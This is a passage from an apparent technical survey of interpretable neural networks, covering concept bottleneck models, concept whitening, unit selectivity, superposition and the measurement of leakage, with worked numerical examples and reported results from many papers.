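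A bottleneck can also fail with a complete list of concepts if f is too simple. In another of their tasks, the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. The concepts determine the answer, but no linear layer can compute it from them. The plain bottlenecks got about 51%, close to guessing, while the ordinary network got 99%. A stronger f would fix this but make it harder to see how each concept affects the prediction.

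### A vector for each concept

The last row of the table shows the first of two common repairs, the concept embedding model. It represents each concept by a vector, a list of m numbers, instead of a single value. For every photograph, the network computes one vector v⁺ for the concept's presence and another v⁻ for its absence. From the two together it predicts the probability p that the concept is present, and it then passes on the mixture

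v = p · v⁺ + (1 − p) · v⁻

Suppose m = 2, v⁺ = (2, 1), v⁻ = (0, −1) and p = 0.1. The last layer receives (0.2, −0.8). If an expert says the concept is present, p becomes 1 and the last layer receives (2, 1). To prepare the network for such corrections, the training program uses the true value instead of the predicted p in the mixture with a probability of 25% for each concept.

In their experiments on photographs, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used sixteen numbers per concept, so the last layer of the bird model took 1,792 numbers as input instead of 112. The extra numbers can carry information that the listed concepts leave out. This explains the gain on the faces, where the model was more accurate than even the ordinary network. Corrections also remained effective on the faces, while they helped plain bottlenecks little.

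But the model is harder to read. A person still sees "red wing: 0.95", while the last layer receives sixteen numbers that vary from one red-winged bird to another. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that, among photographs where a concept was present, birds of the same species tended to have similar vectors for that concept. The vector for one feature evidently also contained clues to the species.

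The researchers saw another sign of this when they deliberately entered wrong corrections. The model tolerated a few of these better than plain bottlenecks did, perhaps, they suggest, because the "wrong" vectors still carried useful information about the label. This protects users from occasional slips, but it also means that a prediction can stay the same when a user changes the concept that supposedly explains it. With the complete list of bird concepts, plain bottlenecks generally gained more from correct values, except under sequential training, so the extra capacity is most useful when the list has gaps.

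The vectors can also encode a concept that is missing from the list. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes a synthetic task about robots in which the list omits a concept about their feet. A probe trained on the vectors of robots with foot types the model had not seen in training recovered foot shape with 99% accuracy. A probe trained on familiar foot types was between 30% and 90% accurate on the new ones. The vectors contained the information, but in a form that did not carry over reliably from familiar robots to new ones, and the model made little use of it.

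### An unlabelled channel beside the concepts

The second repair keeps one value per concept and adds a residual channel, so the last layer receives both ĉ and a set of unlabelled values r. Some designs put r in the same layer as the concepts. Others compute a second set of scores directly from the image features and add them to the scores from the concepts.

Such a channel can also carry information about the listed concepts. In the cardinal example, suppose an unlabelled unit also responded to the reddish light and added 5 to the cardinal's score. After the expert sets "red wing" to 0, the cardinal still scores higher, 3.6 to 2.6. The expert can't tell from the concept list why her correction failed.

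Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues observed this failure in practice. Correcting concepts had little effect on the accuracy of bottlenecks with residual channels, and after several corrections even plain bottlenecks were more accurate. The researchers had matched the residual channel's size to their own model's, so the bird network had 1,680 unlabelled values beside its 112 concepts. A narrower channel might have given the concepts more influence.

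The bypass can be even larger in text models. Yang (2025), in *CLMN*, objects that concept vectors obscure meanings people could otherwise understand, and adds logical rules that relate concepts, such as the food and service in a restaurant review, to the label. But Yang expects predictions from these rules alone to perform badly, so the final classifier uses the original text features as well as the concept vectors. Changing "food" from bad to good therefore may not raise the predicted rating, and the rules may not describe how the classifier reached that rating.

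Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to make corrections reach the residual channel. Their network predicts an average and a variance for the log-odds of each concept and residual unit, along with the covariance of each pair, which measures how strongly they tend to vary together. For one concept with average μ_c and variance s_c, and one residual unit with average μ_r and covariance s_rc with the concept, a correction to the value z changes the residual unit's average to

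μ_r + (s_rc / s_c) · (z − μ_c)

Suppose μ_c = 2, s_c = 1, μ_r = 1.5 and s_rc = 0.8. Correcting the concept to z = −3, which means it is almost certainly absent, changes the residual average to 1.5 + 0.8 · (−5) = −2.5, so the residual unit goes from probably on to probably off. If the covariance s_rc were 0, the residual average would stay at 1.5.

An additional training loss penalises the network for predicting the wrong label when every listed concept has its true value and the residual units have adjusted to match. This discourages the last layer from relying on the residual channel alone. Marcou and colleagues cut the list for birds from 112 concepts to 22, and the list for a set of animal photographs from 85 to 9. They report that their method is more accurate than competing methods on incomplete lists and that corrections are still effective.

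Their method makes the residual channel more responsive but no easier to interpret, since its units still have no names. The adjustment also depends on which features usually occur together. If nearly all brown-winged birds in the training photographs have short tails, correcting the wing to brown may shift a residual unit towards its value for short tails, even when the bird being corrected has a long one.

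### The accuracy gap since 2023

Other work has tried to recover accuracy without letting information bypass the concepts. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, attached a second side head just before the bottleneck and trained it to predict the final label. This applies the final-label supervision of 2014 to a concept model. The supervision shapes the layers that compute the concepts, but the model still makes its final prediction from the concept values alone.

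They also added a concept orthogonality loss, which compares the activations of pairs of photographs in the layer before the concepts. The loss is lower when photographs that share a concept value have similar activations and photographs with different values have perpendicular ones.

| Model | Bird species accuracy | Bird concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 82.3% | not applicable |
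| Independent bottleneck | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Joint bottleneck | 80.1% | 93.2% |
| Concept embedding model | 82.5% | 94.8% |
| Bottleneck with the extra label loss | 83.6% | 93.9% |
| Bottleneck with both extra losses | 84.1% | 97.3% |

With the label loss alone, the model predicted species more accurately than the ordinary network, but predicted concepts less accurately than the independent bottleneck. Adding the orthogonality loss removed that disadvantage. With both losses, the model also beat the ordinary network on animal photographs, by 97.0% to 96.2%, and on images of cancer tissue, by 54.2% to 51.1%. However, none of these ordinary networks used the concept labels, which Koh and colleagues had already found to improve an ordinary bird network. A bottleneck therefore need not be less accurate than a network trained without concept labels, but the bottleneck itself may still reduce accuracy.

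Label-free bottlenecks, which do without human annotators, pose a different problem. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that high accuracy in some of these models says nothing about the concepts. If h is the vector of image features and both g and f are linear, with weights W_c and W_f, the prediction is

W_f · (W_c · h) = (W_f · W_c) · h

which is just one linear classifier applied to the image features. With enough concepts on the list, almost nothing is lost on the way, whatever their names. Such models scored above 85% on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, when the "concepts" were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law.

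Tapli and colleagues added a nonlinear step to g, after which random strings lowered accuracy by roughly 25 points. They then compared the bottleneck with a linear classifier trained on the same image features. On ImageNet100, the classifier got 91.3% and the bottleneck 82.3%. On Places365, a set of photographs of scenes, the classifier got 47.3% and the bottleneck 33.6%. Training f to match both the linear classifier's scores and the correct labels raised the bottleneck's accuracy to 85.5% on ImageNet100 and 35.4% on Places365.

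The gap varied greatly with the models that supplied the features and the concept scores. On ImageNet100, the bottleneck's accuracy was 90.1% when it kept the same image features but took its concept scores from a different image-text model. With the strongest image features Tapli and colleagues tried, it reached 96.1%, against 96.6% for the linear classifier. By 2026, a bottleneck could lose less than one point of accuracy on a task with clearly separated classes and good features, but could still lose more than ten on a harder task. Even the small gaps need a caveat, because Tapli and colleagues had not yet tested their improved models for leakage, in which concept values carry information beyond what their names describe.

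### Corrections in recent models

Recent evidence on corrections is mostly favourable, but it still comes from simulated experts. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a penalty meant to limit how much information the concept layer carries. The accuracy of models trained with this penalty rose steadily as the simulated expert corrected more groups of concepts.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses written captions as the bottleneck, with a text classifier that predicts the label from the caption. On images from the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong, adding one concept to each caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 points, depending on the dataset. On a set of flower photographs, accuracy rose from 60.6% to 72.8%. The added phrase was the top-ranked concept for the correct class, so choosing it required knowing the answer. The experiment shows that the classifier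 responds to the caption, but an expert who did not know the flower's name might choose a less helpful phrase.

*Measuring What Matters* compares concepts from different sources. Corrections made most models more accurate when the concepts were the true ones built into the synthetic task or were discovered from the data, but could make models less accurate when the concepts came from automatically generated lists.

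The same work found that a correction can have almost no effect in probabilistic concept bottleneck models. For each concept, these models learn one fixed vector for "present" and another for "absent", and a correction replaces the vector computed from the image with the appropriate one. Training fits both vectors to the model's own concept detector. If the detector can't recognise a concept, the two vectors end up nearly identical, so an expert can do little to correct the concepts the model is worst at recognising.

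## Giving each concept its own unit or direction

A concept bottleneck gives each concept its own unit by discarding everything else in the layer. Other methods keep the rest of the layer and try to align each concept with one unit, which an ordinary side head doesn't do.

### Decoding a concept and finding it in one place

In the earlier example, with units u = w + b and v = w + 2b, a side head can recover "red wing" as w = 2u − v. To change w from 1 to 0 without changing b, "hooked beak", a birdwatcher has to lower both u and v by 1. If she lowers only u, by 0.5, the side head's value for the wing still falls to 0, but the value for the beak, v − u, rises by 0.5. If wing colour has its own unit, she only has to change one number. She can also check what that unit responds to by looking at the photographs that activate it most.

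A layer's activations are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per unit. A concept that a linear side head can decode has a direction in this space, but that direction may not be an axis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that only some layers favor features that line up with the axes. If a layer applies a function such as max(0, x) to each unit separately, the axes differ from other directions. If it doesn't, a recoding such as u and v works just as well as separate units for w and b.

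### Concept whitening

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, replaced one normalisation layer of an image network with a module that works in two steps. The first step, whitening, shifts, scales and mixes the activations so that each has a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and no correlation with the others. The second rotates the result so that each chosen axis responds as strongly as possible to examples of one concept. For activations z with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the output is

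Qᵀ · W · (z − μ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹ and QᵀQ = I

The matrix W whitens the activations and Q rotates them. Whitened activations stay white under any rotation, so the module can use one that aligns the axes with the concepts.

Suppose a layer has two units, h₁ and h₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8. Their sum has variance 1 + 1 + 1.6 = 3.6, the difference h₂ − h₁ has variance 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4, and the sum and difference are uncorrelated. Dividing the sum by its standard deviation, 1.90, and the difference by its own, 0.63, completes the whitening. A 45-degree rotation then lines up the axes with the concepts.

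| Stage | Average for "red wing" | Average for "hooked beak" | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.8 |
| After whitening | (1.58, −1.58) | (1.58, 1.58) | 0 |
| After rotation | (2.24, 0) | (0, 2.24) | 0 |

Batch normalisation would not change this example, since both units already have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It standardises each unit separately, so it leaves the correlations between units, as *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) points out. The example is also unusual in that whitening leaves no overlap between the concepts. With other averages, they might still overlap after whitening, and a rotation can't separate them because it preserves angles.

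The main loss updates the network's weights while Q stays fixed. After every 20 batches, the program uses the concept examples to update Q while everything else stays fixed. Because the concept examples send no gradient to the earlier layers, this step doesn't train those layers to compute a concept and only finds the best direction available. When Chen and colleagues put the module at the second layer, the photographs with the highest values on the "airplane" axis mostly showed white or grey objects on blue backgrounds. When they put it at the sixteenth layer, the top photographs matched the concept.

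The main task was to classify the scenes in Places365. The concept examples were objects cropped from a different dataset, so the scene photographs needed no concept labels. After one further pass of training, the accuracy of an 18-layer residual network went from 54.5% to 53.9%, and that of a 50-layer one from 54.7% to 54.9%. Two other networks changed by 0.3 points or less. Each run aligned only three axes, though, in layers that can have hundreds. Aligning nine concepts instead of three lowered accuracy by less than half a point, but we can't infer from this how aligning most of a layer would affect accuracy.

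Chen and colleagues measured the purity of each concept's axis by its AUC, the probability that a random example of the concept scores higher on the axis than a random example of another concept. At the sixteenth layer, the AUC was 0.993 for "airplane", 0.966 for "person" and 0.906 for "bed", compared with 0.818, 0.757 and 0.692 at the second layer. Across 14 concepts, the axes were generally purer than both the best single units of an ordinary network and directions fitted to that network after training.

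They also trained a network with an ordinary auxiliary loss that trained seven units to predict one concept each. For each network, they divided the average similarity between images of different concepts by the average similarity between images of the same concept. This ratio was 0.94 in a standard network, 0.85 with the auxiliary loss and 0.35 with concept whitening. A concept loss can therefore leave the representations of different concepts pointing in much the same direction. But the comparison covers the whole layer, and a loss on seven units provides little training signal to separate concepts in the other units.

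A pure axis may still matter little to the prediction. In a network that classified skin lesions as malignant or benign, Chen and colleagues aligned two of 512 axes with concepts: patients under 20 and lesions of at least 10 mm. Shuffling the values on the age axis hardly changed the loss. The size axis mattered more than about three quarters of the axes, but the most important axis had no label. It seemed to respond to the borders of lesions, which doctors also use in diagnosis.

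### Concepts that go together

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that complete decorrelation may be too strong a requirement, because concepts such as "airplane" and "sky" often occur together. Suppose the labels for these two have a correlation of 0.8. Two uncorrelated axes can't both match them. The best compromise that treats the concepts equally gives each axis a correlation of about 0.89 with its own concept. If both labels are rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the airplane axis is then

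1.49 · airplane − 0.75 · sky

A photograph of an empty sky gets a lower "airplane" value than a photograph with no sky and no airplane, though neither contains an airplane. The axis measures how much more airplane there is than expected given the sky, so its label is inaccurate. The purity test could easily miss this because its images were cropped to single objects.

Decorrelation can help when the correlation is an accident of the training data. If hooked beaks mostly appear in front of cliffs, removing the correlation makes the beak axis less likely to respond to bare rock. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* reports a similar benefit for probes. But a covariance matrix doesn't show whether a correlation holds outside the training data, so whitening removes both accidental and lasting correlations. Chen and colleagues suggest a softer version, in which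 several correlated units share a general topic and only the topics are uncorrelated.

### Object parts without part labels

Concept whitening needs examples of each concept. In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) tried to make each filter respond to a single object part without using part labels. A filter is a small set of weights that a convolutional network applies at every position in an image to produce an n × n grid of activations called a feature map.

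Their loss compares each feature map with a set of templates. Each position in the grid has a positive template, whose value is highest at that position, falls to zero a quarter of the grid's width away, and is negative beyond that. A single negative template has negative values everywhere. The program assigns each filter to the category of images that activates it most. For images in that category, the loss pushes the feature map towards the positive template centred on its strongest activation. For all other images, it pushes the map towards the negative template. A filter that responds to both the head and the legs of a cat, or to both cats and dogs, has a high loss.

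To measure part interpretability, Zhang and colleagues took the strongest 0.5% of a filter's activations and marked the regions of the photographs they came from. They compared each region with hand-drawn outlines of parts, dividing the area of overlap by the total area the two shapes cover. If a region of 40 squares and a head of 60 squares share 20, the result is 20/80, or 0.25. A result above 0.2 counted as a match. They calculated the share of photographs in which the filter matched each part, and used the highest share as the filter's score.

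The table shows results for three standard networks on six kinds of animal. "One animal" means a network had to recognise only one kind.

| Task and network | Part interpretability, ordinary | Part interpretability, with filter loss | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with filter loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One animal, VGG-16 | 0.495 | 0.770 | 98.7% | 95.4% |
| One animal, VGG-M | 0.357 | 0.708 | 96.8% | 94.2% |
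| One animal, VGG-S | 0.257 | 0.390 | 97.7% | 95.5% |
| Six animals, VGG-16 | 0.723 | 0.897 | 89.7% | 91.6% |
| Six animals, VGG-M | 0.502 | 0.734 | 81.9% | 88.0% |
| Six animals, VGG-S | 0.435 | 0.601 | 78.2% | 86.1% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose on the harder task because clearer filters early in training made later learning easier. The modified networks also had an extra convolutional layer, which may explain some of the gain.

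The interpretability scores also need some caution, because the modified networks multiply each feature map by its positive template, which removes activations far from the peak. Some of the better overlap therefore comes from the design rather than from learning. A second test avoids this problem by using only the peak's position, measuring how much its distance from landmarks such as the head varied between photographs of birds. For VGG-16, the variation fell from 13.7% to 7.6% of the image's diagonal, so the filters did follow parts more consistently.

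The first test used broad parts. A bird had only four (head, torso, legs and tail), with wings counted as torso, so a high score doesn't mean a filter detects anything as specific as a red wing. Someone also has to look at each filter to name its part. According to *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019), the loss assumes each image contains only one target object. Each filter also belongs to one category, so the network can't use the same "hooked beak" filter for both falcons and parrots.

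### Are selective units good units?

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks benefit from units that respond mainly to one class. They measured a unit's selectivity as

(m − r) / (m + r)

where m is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most and r is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 0.6 for cardinals and 0.2 for other birds has a selectivity of 0.5. They subtracted α times the average selectivity from the usual loss, so a positive α makes units more selective and a negative one makes them less so.

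In an 18-layer residual network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, setting α to −1 reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. At α = −3, selectivity was only 0.12, and accuracy was about the same as with no selectivity loss. Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest positive α tested, and accuracy fell to about 25% at α = 5. A 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20.

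Leavitt and Morcos tested whether selectivity had moved from single units to other directions. They searched for the weighted sums of units with the highest selectivity and found that these had become less selective too. The loss had therefore changed what the layers represented, without reducing accuracy.

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found, however, that suppressing selectivity in the early and middle layers from the start of training, with α = −20, lowered accuracy throughout. Accuracy slowly recovered when the penalty was removed after the first few passes through the data. Selective units may therefore help a network learn even if the finished network could work with fewer of them. But this penalty was much stronger than the one that improved accuracy in 2020, so the two results are compatible.

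These experiments are evidence against treating class selectivity as a sign that a unit is useful. They are weaker evidence about units for concepts, because a unit can be selective for a concept without being very selective for any one class. Suppose 100 of 200 bird species have crests, and a unit has an activation of 1 for every crested bird and 0 for every other bird. Its average activation is 1 for any crested species and about 0.50 across the other 199 species, so its class selectivity is only 0.34. A loss that pushes class selectivity towards 1 would discourage this unit, although a birdwatcher would find it easy to understand. Accuracy may fall partly because the network loses shared features like this one.

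### Superposition and the cost of a private unit

In a layer with n units, at most n directions can be perpendicular to one another. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) points out that if there are more independent concepts than units, the concepts can't all have their own units or perpendicular directions. Networks can still store more features than they have dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition.

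One unit can hold two concepts if it stores h = w − b, where w is 1 if a photograph shows a red wing, b is 1 if it shows a hooked beak, and each is otherwise 0. The next layer can recover "red wing" as max(0, h) and "hooked beak" as max(0, −h). This fails only when both are present, because h is then 0. If each concept appears independently in 5% of photographs, both appear in 0.25% of them. Reserving the unit for wings would lose the beak in the 5% of photographs that show one. If each concept appeared in half the photographs, both would appear in a quarter of them, and sharing would lose its advantage because each failure loses two concepts.

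Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were nearly always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature also registers as 0.31 on each of its neighbours and −0.81 on the other two. The function max(0, x) sets the negative values to zero, and adding a negative constant first can do the same to the small positive ones.

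The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units, so reserving a unit for one concept can displace many rare features, which the network must then drop or crowd into the remaining units. Reserving a unit for each of the 112 bird concepts would take up about a fifth of a 512-unit layer. Tens of thousands of concepts would need far more units, and Steerling-8B instead gives each concept a learned direction. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of what they saw in their small networks carries over to real ones.

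### Recent evidence on lining up concepts with units

A concept can be easy to decode from a network without having its own unit. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) describes networks trained on synthetic data generated from five hidden variables, with one unit available for each. The variables were easy to decode linearly, but they lined up with single units slowly, and the outcome depended heavily on the starting weights. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made alignment faster and more reliable. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that weight decay also changes how much superposition occurs in small networks.

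Other methods use more units. *DUNE* (2026) separates the mixed features of a trained network without reducing its accuracy, but the new representation can be eight times as large as the original. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) gives each concept a small vector and uses a loss to train the vector's length to predict the concept's label. Concept whitening has also been used beyond photographs. For instance, *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025) applies it to a network that classifies crystalline materials.

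Researchers have not settled whether to encourage monosemantic units, which respond to a single feature, according to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). It cites one study in which making units less monosemantic improved performance and another in which monosemanticity rose with a model's capacity. The effect of model size may vary between units. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), units with counterparts in other models were monosemantic more often in larger models, while the remaining units were monosemantic less often.

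*Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (Ranka, Pandere and D'souza, 2026) tested a training loss that penalises differences between the weights of neighbouring units on a grid, without using concept labels. In an image model with 100 classes, the selectivity of single units barely changed, from 0.234 to 0.236 on a scale from 0 to 1, and accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6%.

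The loss did change how groups of units affected the output. For each class, Ranka and colleagues took the 16 units that the class activated most and copied their values from a photograph of that class into the network's processing of another photograph. This changed the output 1.68 times as much as copying 16 random units in the ordinary model, and 2.79 times as much in the model trained with the loss. However, they trained only three models at each setting, and a test comparing the models' averages found no statistically significant difference. Like Leavitt and Morcos, they measured selectivity by class, so their result for individual units would miss units that had become more selective for a texture or a part.

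## Testing whether the network uses a concept as labelled

Chen and colleagues aligned one axis of their skin-lesion network with patients' age, yet shuffling the values on that axis hardly changed the loss. Whether a layer represents a concept (presence) and whether the output depends on it (use) are therefore separate questions. A third is whether the value matches its label (meaning), because a value named "red wing" may be present and in use but also carry information about the beak.

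A low auxiliary loss or a successful probe shows only that information about the concept is present in the hidden layer. Testing whether the network uses that information means changing the concept's value and observing the output. Testing whether the value means what its label says requires finding out what else it can predict.

A concept bottleneck guarantees that the output depends on the concept values as a group, since nothing else reaches the last layer. But an individual value may not represent the concept it is labelled with.

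### Two values that both mean "yes"

Suppose wrens and sparrows both have striped wings, and a bottleneck gives "striped wing" a value of 0.99 for a wren and 0.91 for a sparrow. Both values mean yes, and the concept losses are small, at 0.01 and 0.09. But the last layer can compute

wren score = 100 · (striped wing) − 95

which is 4 for the wren and −4 for the sparrow. As probabilities of "wren", these are 98% and 2%. The network has told two species apart by a feature they share, and someone who reads "striped wing: yes" can't learn why it chose one over the other.

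This also interferes with corrections. If a birdwatcher sees the sparrow's stripes and sets the value to 1, the score rises to 5. The network then switches from the correct answer to "wren", even though the value she entered was accurate.

Extra information of this kind in a concept value is called leakage, and joint training encourages it. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested for leakage in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* by training models to grade knee X-rays with only one of the ten usual concepts. They compared each model with a predictor given the radiologists' true value for that concept. The table shows the root-mean-square errors, in severity grades.

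| Model | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Predictor given the true values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint models did nearly as well with one concept as with ten, and much better than is possible from the true value of that concept alone. The extra information about severity must have passed through the single number that was supposed to describe a concept such as bone spurs.

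The sequential models had lower errors than the predictor with true values for nine of the ten concepts and equal errors for the other, though Margeloiu and colleagues regard the two as similar. Part of this difference may be harmless, because radiologists grade these features in whole steps, and a predicted value between two steps may describe a bone spur more exactly than the official grade.

### Success with irrelevant concepts

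In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed that leakage can occur even when the concept predictor never receives a gradient from the label. The task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so the true value of both concepts was always "no" and could not help. They trained the concept predictor first, froze it, and then trained a second network to predict odd or even from its two outputs. The second network reached 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

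This worked because a predicted probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", so two images that are both clearly not a 4 can get different probabilities. The probability for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images varied most. That position alone is enough to predict whether the digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

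Mahinpei and colleagues then replaced the concepts with random ones. Each was a weighted sum of an image's pixels with a random cut-off, so it meant nothing to a person. The task was again to classify digits as odd or even, using only 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from true yes-or-no values | Accuracy from predicted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
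| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that took the pixels directly as input got 99%. With enough concepts, their values carry most of the image's information, whatever the concepts are. Predicting Parkinson's disease well from a model's estimate of "increased tremors" doesn't show that tremors and the disease are related in the data.

A third experiment left one concept off the list. The label was "yes" when at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were present, but a jointly trained bottleneck had labels and units for only two of them. A predictor given only the true values of those two can reach an AUC of at most 0.875, because when they disagree the label depends entirely on the third. The bottleneck reached 0.999. Each of its two units also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, where an uninformative unit would score 0.5.

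Adding an unlabelled unit did not fix this. The extra unit did not reliably learn the missing concept, and in some runs it carried information about the two labelled concepts.

### Measuring leakage

Accuracy can't reveal leakage, since both birds in the earlier example have the right concept value and the right species. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, therefore measure information. Let cᵢ be the true value of concept i, ĉᵢ the predicted value and y the label. Their concepts-task leakage score is

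CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

Here H(y) is the entropy of the label, a measure of its uncertainty, and I is mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If wrens and sparrows are equally common, H(y) is 1 bit. The true value of "striped wing" gives 0 bits of information about the species because both have stripes, while the predicted value gives the full bit. The score is therefore 1, the maximum.

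A second score, interconcept leakage, measures how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than their true values do:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)·H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)·H(cⱼ)))

Leakage scores can differ between models with nearly identical accuracy. Parisini and colleagues trained two joint bottlenecks on images of coloured 3D shapes, the first with a weight of 0.1 on the concept loss and the second with 0.01. Both models had concept and label accuracies that rounded to 100%. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the first model did as well as a last layer trained on true concepts, but the second fell 67 percentage points short. Both leakage scores were higher for the second model.

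Parisini and colleagues repeated this comparison with many models on eight datasets. The correlation between the CTL score and the accuracy lost in this way ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and it was 0.72 for the bird photographs. An older measure, the oracle impurity score, is calculated by training extra networks to predict each concept from the value of another. Its correlation with the lost accuracy was only 0.44 for the bird photographs and −0.06 for a set of skin lesions. The impurity score was also well above zero for models whose concept values could only be 0 or 1, which Parisini and colleagues count as free of leakage.

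*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reports that its penalty lowers the oracle impurity score and the related niche impurity score, even when the concept list has large gaps. But Parisini and colleagues found that the niche score tended to fall as leakage rose, so a lower niche score is not good evidence that the penalty works. Even the newer scores may not be comparable between publications. To compute the interconcept score, *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* takes the difference before dividing by the entropies, while Parisini and colleagues divide first.

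A low leakage score also doesn't show that the network uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* reports average leakage (CTL) scores of 0.052 for a plain bottleneck, 0.098 for a concept embedding model, 0.108 for a probabilistic model and 0.002 for a design called ECBM, based on one training run of each. ECBM's score is so low because its label prediction comes straight from the image and bypasses the concepts.

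### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to round every concept value to 0 or 1 before it reaches the last layer. The wren and the sparrow would then both have a 1, so the last layer could not use that value to tell them apart. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding on artificial data in which the concepts carried no information about the label. Models that used unrounded probabilities still had high accuracy, while rounding reduced accuracy to about 50%, as it should have. But rounding also discards real uncertainty, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1, and it lowered accuracy in the comparison of bird models described earlier.

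Rounding can't help if the whole pattern of yes-or-no values identifies the species. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in the standard bird photographs in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. The species-wide vote lets a network get every concept right just by recognising the species. The leakage scores would miss this because they count only information beyond what the labels contain.

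Crowd workers' answers for individual photographs agree with the species-wide labels only about 82% of the time. Bottlenecks with concept accuracies above 95% must therefore often be predicting features that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers directly on the answers for individual photographs, the best one named the species correctly 37.5% of the time, while widely used concept models exceed 70%. A model that relied only on visible features could still exceed 37.5%, because each photograph had only one annotator and an image can show more detail than a yes-or-no answer records. But the gap is too large to treat the higher accuracies as evidence that the models reason from the named features.

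They also restricted how much of a photograph each concept value could depend on. With an ordinary network, whose features can depend on most of the image, a probe recovered the species from the concept values 72% of the time. When each feature depended on only a small patch, the probe's accuracy fell to 43%, close to what the individual annotations support. Training jointly on the species labels raised the probe's accuracy again but made the concept values less accurate.

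A network that uses small patches can still look at the wrong one. With species-wide labels, the network often based its values for body, wing and tail concepts on the bird's head. In a concept embedding model, covering the relevant body part hardly changed the concept's value. Margeloiu and colleagues had seen signs of this in 2021, when their maps of the pixels that influenced "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and those for "leg colour" missed the legs. They cautioned that the mapping methods might be unreliable, but the test of covering body parts doesn't depend on such maps.

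Training the concept predictor separately keeps the label loss from altering the concept values, although the experiment with missing 4s and 5s shows that some leakage remains. Separate training also lowers accuracy. The sequential bottleneck that Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou trained classified 76.3% of the birds correctly, about four percentage points less than their joint one. Joint training with a larger weight on the concept loss is a compromise. Parisini and colleagues found that leakage fell as this weight rose, but levelled off before reaching zero. They also found that weights above about 10 could make the labels harder to learn or increase leakage again.

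Other remedies penalise dependence between concept values. Concept whitening only removes correlation, and uncorrelated values can still be dependent. For example, if one value is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and another is its square, their correlation is zero, yet the first determines the second. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a whitened network on digits and could still predict each of three concepts from any of the layer's axes. They recommend penalising mutual information instead, provided the concepts are independent. For concepts that often occur together, such as "airplane" and "sky", this penalty would distort the values, as whitening does.

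*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* avoids this difficulty by using the loss on hidden values described earlier, which penalises each value separately for information unrelated to its own concept. If the penalty worked perfectly, the wren and the sparrow would have the same value for "striped wing", and the last layer would need another concept to separate them.

### The case for keeping some leakage

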